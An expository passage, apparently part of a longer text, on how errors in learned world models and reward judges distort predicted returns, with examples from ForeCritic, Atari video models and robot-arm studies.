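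A small example shows how training on whole runs can go wrong. Program A succeeds with probability 0.8 and program B with probability 0.3. Each run also logs ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries, which are "yes" 10% of the time for A and 90% of the time for B. A simple model describes each program by a single rate for all eleven entries, counting success as one of them. The best fit is 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so the model ranks the worse program higher. Fitting the same model to the success entry alone gives the right ranking. This failure requires a model too simple to treat the entries separately, but a large model whose training loss comes mostly from irrelevant details may have a milder form of it.

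The direct predictor is at most √(2κ) less accurate than the ideal one, where κ is its cross-entropy loss minus the lowest achievable loss. This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, but it guarantees accuracy within 5 percentage points of the ideal only if κ is very small, at most 0.00125.

Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of programs. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, up from 54.5% before this training. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it, it was right 71.5% of the time. Running both programs and choosing the one with the better validation score picks the one with the better test score in 72.2% of the pairs in the full collection. All 26 tasks appeared in the training data, so we can't tell from these results how ForeCritic would do on a new kind of task.

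They then used it inside three programming agents. Two normally run every candidate, and the third, ForeAgent, normally uses a language model to choose which ones to run.

| Agent | Mean score, original | Mean score, ForeCritic | Time per task, original | Time per task, ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.599 | 3,164 s | 725 s |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.609 | 3,711 s | 497 s |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.607 | 4,111 s | 884 s |

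These are single runs on ten tasks, so small differences in score mean little. The time savings are large, but a fast selector is useful only if it is accurate. All three agents scored lower than with their original method when they used a selector that was right on just 56% of pairs.

A world reward model can't always replace a generated world. A program is complete before anyone runs it, but a web agent has to see the next page before choosing its next action. ForeCritic doesn't generate that page, so an agent can't practise in it. A direct predictor of an agent's success would also have to learn from episodes of many policies, and training against its predictions would again select for its errors.

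### Predicted and real returns in video worlds

Some recent studies measure value error directly. *Events, Not Pixels* (Liu and Tang, 2026) compares predicted and real returns for Atari games. A video model receives some real frames and a recorded sequence of actions, then generates the next 60 frames. A separate detector, trained on each game, reads the rewards from the images. The game's emulator replays the same actions to supply the real rewards. All rewards count as +1, −1 or 0, and γ is 0.99.

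In Boxing, the model DIAMOND predicted an average return of 6.67, while the real average was 2.31. The gap is small by the standards of the bounds, at about a tenth of the largest possible return over 60 steps, but the prediction is almost three times the real average.

Liu and Tang also replaced some of the generated frames with real ones to find where the errors arise. Across 44 combinations of game, model and data, replacing only the frames around rewards and endings removed a median of 70% of the return error. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen frames removed 17%, and replacing the frames with the largest pixel errors removed 15%. The frames around rewards had slightly lower pixel error than the rest, but a Pong frame can be almost perfect by that measure and still lack the contact between ball and paddle.

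This comparison, which pairs a learned reward with both real and learned dynamics, is close to the four-value table for the parcel robot. For DIAMOND on the game Freeway, replacing every generated frame with the real one removed 86% of the error. The other 14% remains even with perfect dynamics, and comes from the detector and from the last step, which the detector can't read. Such a split depends on the reward model. In Boxing, most of the error with the separate detector came from frames away from the real scoring events, but the scoring events accounted for more of it with DIAMOND's own reward output. The actions in these tests came from recordings, so the split doesn't show what happens to the two errors when a policy trains against them.

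*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared real and generated outcomes for a robot arm that stacks blocks, opens books and scoops snacks. The researchers replayed recorded actions in a video model for 5 seconds and labelled whether each of 50 interactions succeeded in the generated video. The labels didn't come from a learned reward model, so the gap between real and generated outcomes is due to the dynamics alone. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

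| Robot data used to fine-tune the video model | Predicted success | Real success | False successes | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 78% | 60% | 11 | 2 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 54% | 60% | 1 | 4 |

The model whose training data for these tasks contained only expert demonstrations predicted too many successes, probably because experts rarely fail. Adding the policy's own attempts, including failures, made the model predict slightly too few. In both rows, false successes and false failures partly cancel in the predicted success rate. The first model got 13 of the 50 outcomes wrong, or 26%, but its predicted success rate was only 18 percentage points too high.

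False successes matter more than the average gap for the training method in *VLAW*, which generates 500 rollouts per task, keeps those that a learned reward model classifies as successful, and trains the policy to imitate them. The first video model produced 11 false successes out of 39 apparent ones (28%), and the second produced 1 out of 27 (4%). Guo and colleagues report that their full method raised the success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the initial policy, of which the generated rollouts contributed 11.6. They also raise the reward model's threshold to exclude doubtful successes, a simple form of pessimism.

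Fifty clips is a small sample, and each lasts only five seconds. If a task consisted of four such clips, and the second model got each one wrong 10% of the time, its predicted success rate could be off by up to 34 percentage points under the overlap argument. The first model's could be off by up to 70. Both figures hold only if errors don't become more frequent later in the rollout, where the model works from its own generated frames.

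Results on longer tasks suggest that this difficulty is real. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots inside video models, with a small image classifier as the reward model. On the suite with the longest tasks, the initial policy succeeded 13.8% of the time, and training with *WMPO* left that rate unchanged. Their method reached 35.8% with the same number of real trajectories. It starts some rollouts near the critical moments of a task, so the video model has fewer steps to predict. It also uses a better video model and updates it once during training, so shorter rollouts may explain only part of the gain. Jiang and colleagues describe rollouts in which the video model shows a successful grasp but the real robot fails.

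Many other studies report how well predicted and real success rates correlate across policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six robot policies with 90 recorded sessions each. A video model replayed the actions from those sessions, and GPT-5 judged the generated videos. *RoboScape* (2025) reports 0.953 for checkpoints of one policy on a lifting task. People judged the generated videos, and a conventional simulator stood in for the real environment. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877 and gives examples in which hallucinated success leads to large errors.

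A high correlation between predicted and real success rates doesn't rule out a large value error. If a model turned every real success rate x into 0.5 + 0.5x, the correlation would be 1, but a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 60% of the time. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both video models tested made the tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that predicted and real success rates don't always match, although the predictions help to rank policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats agreement on the ranking as a key measure. This measure is reasonable for choosing among existing policies, but an agent that trains in the model can learn behaviour that none of them showed.

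### What a developer can measure

For a generated world with one judgement at the end, a developer can measure several of the quantities in the bounds, but only on a limited set of states for each.

| Quantity | What the measurement takes | States it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Value error of one policy | Real and generated episodes of that policy | Those the policy reaches |
| Judge's error on real outcomes | Human labels for real final states | Real final states |
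| Judge's error on generated outcomes | Human labels for generated final states | Generated final states |
| Dynamics error in the outcome | Real and generated episodes with the same actions | Those along the recorded episodes |
| ε_P | The real next-state distribution for every state and action | All states, so out of reach |

Human labels for generated outcomes make it possible to separate the two errors:

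predicted success − real success = (judge − people, on generated episodes) + (people on generated episodes − real success)

The first bracket is the judge's error and the second is the error from the dynamics. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the second bracket was 18 percentage points for the first video model. If a judge had reported 85% success on the same videos, the first bracket would have added another 7 points. Measuring both brackets before and after training a policy in the model would show whether the two errors had grown together. People can measure them only when a generated outcome is clear enough to label.

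Developers often test the judge only on real episodes. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) evaluates robot policies over 40 generated frames and checks its judge on 48 real episodes with human labels. Even if the judge matched all 48 labels, its error rate on real episodes could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. A perfect match would also be weak evidence that the judge is accurate on generated videos with visual errors, such as a cup fading into the table. Some video models in the study reversed the real ranking of two policies.

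The real success rate is uncertain too. *PlayWorld* uses 20 real trials per policy, which gives a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* uses 5 real trials per task and policy, which gives a standard error of up to 22 points, so a single comparison can't reveal a moderate gap.

Held-out prediction loss is much easier to measure than ε_P, but it isn't the same quantity, partly because it is an average over recorded data, while ε_P is a maximum over all states.

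The two quantities can differ greatly even at a single state. Suppose a page description has 200 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99. The loss is only 0.01 per token, but the model produces the exact page with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If the real site always returns that page, the total variation distance is 0.87. For the same loss, the effect on value is close to zero if most of the wrong pages differ only in their wording, but could be large if they differ in whether the order went through.

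A high loss can also be harmless. If a site shows one of 1,000 news headlines at random, even a perfect model has a loss of about 6.9 for the headline. The loss is the sum of this unavoidable part and the KL divergence between the real and predicted distributions. The bound on the average total variation distance depends only on the divergence: the distance is at most the square root of half the average divergence. An average divergence of 0.02 therefore guarantees an average distance of at most 0.1, but to calculate the divergence from the loss, the developer has to know how random the real site is.

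*DRILL* (2026) notes that developers still typically train video models to predict the next step, even when the purpose is to improve a robot policy. Its method instead trains a policy briefly inside the video model, measures the policy's return in a target simulator, and updates the video model to raise that return. This accounts for the combined effect of reward errors, transition errors and the policy's response to them. But each update requires returns from outside the generated world, which was meant to reduce the need for such data.
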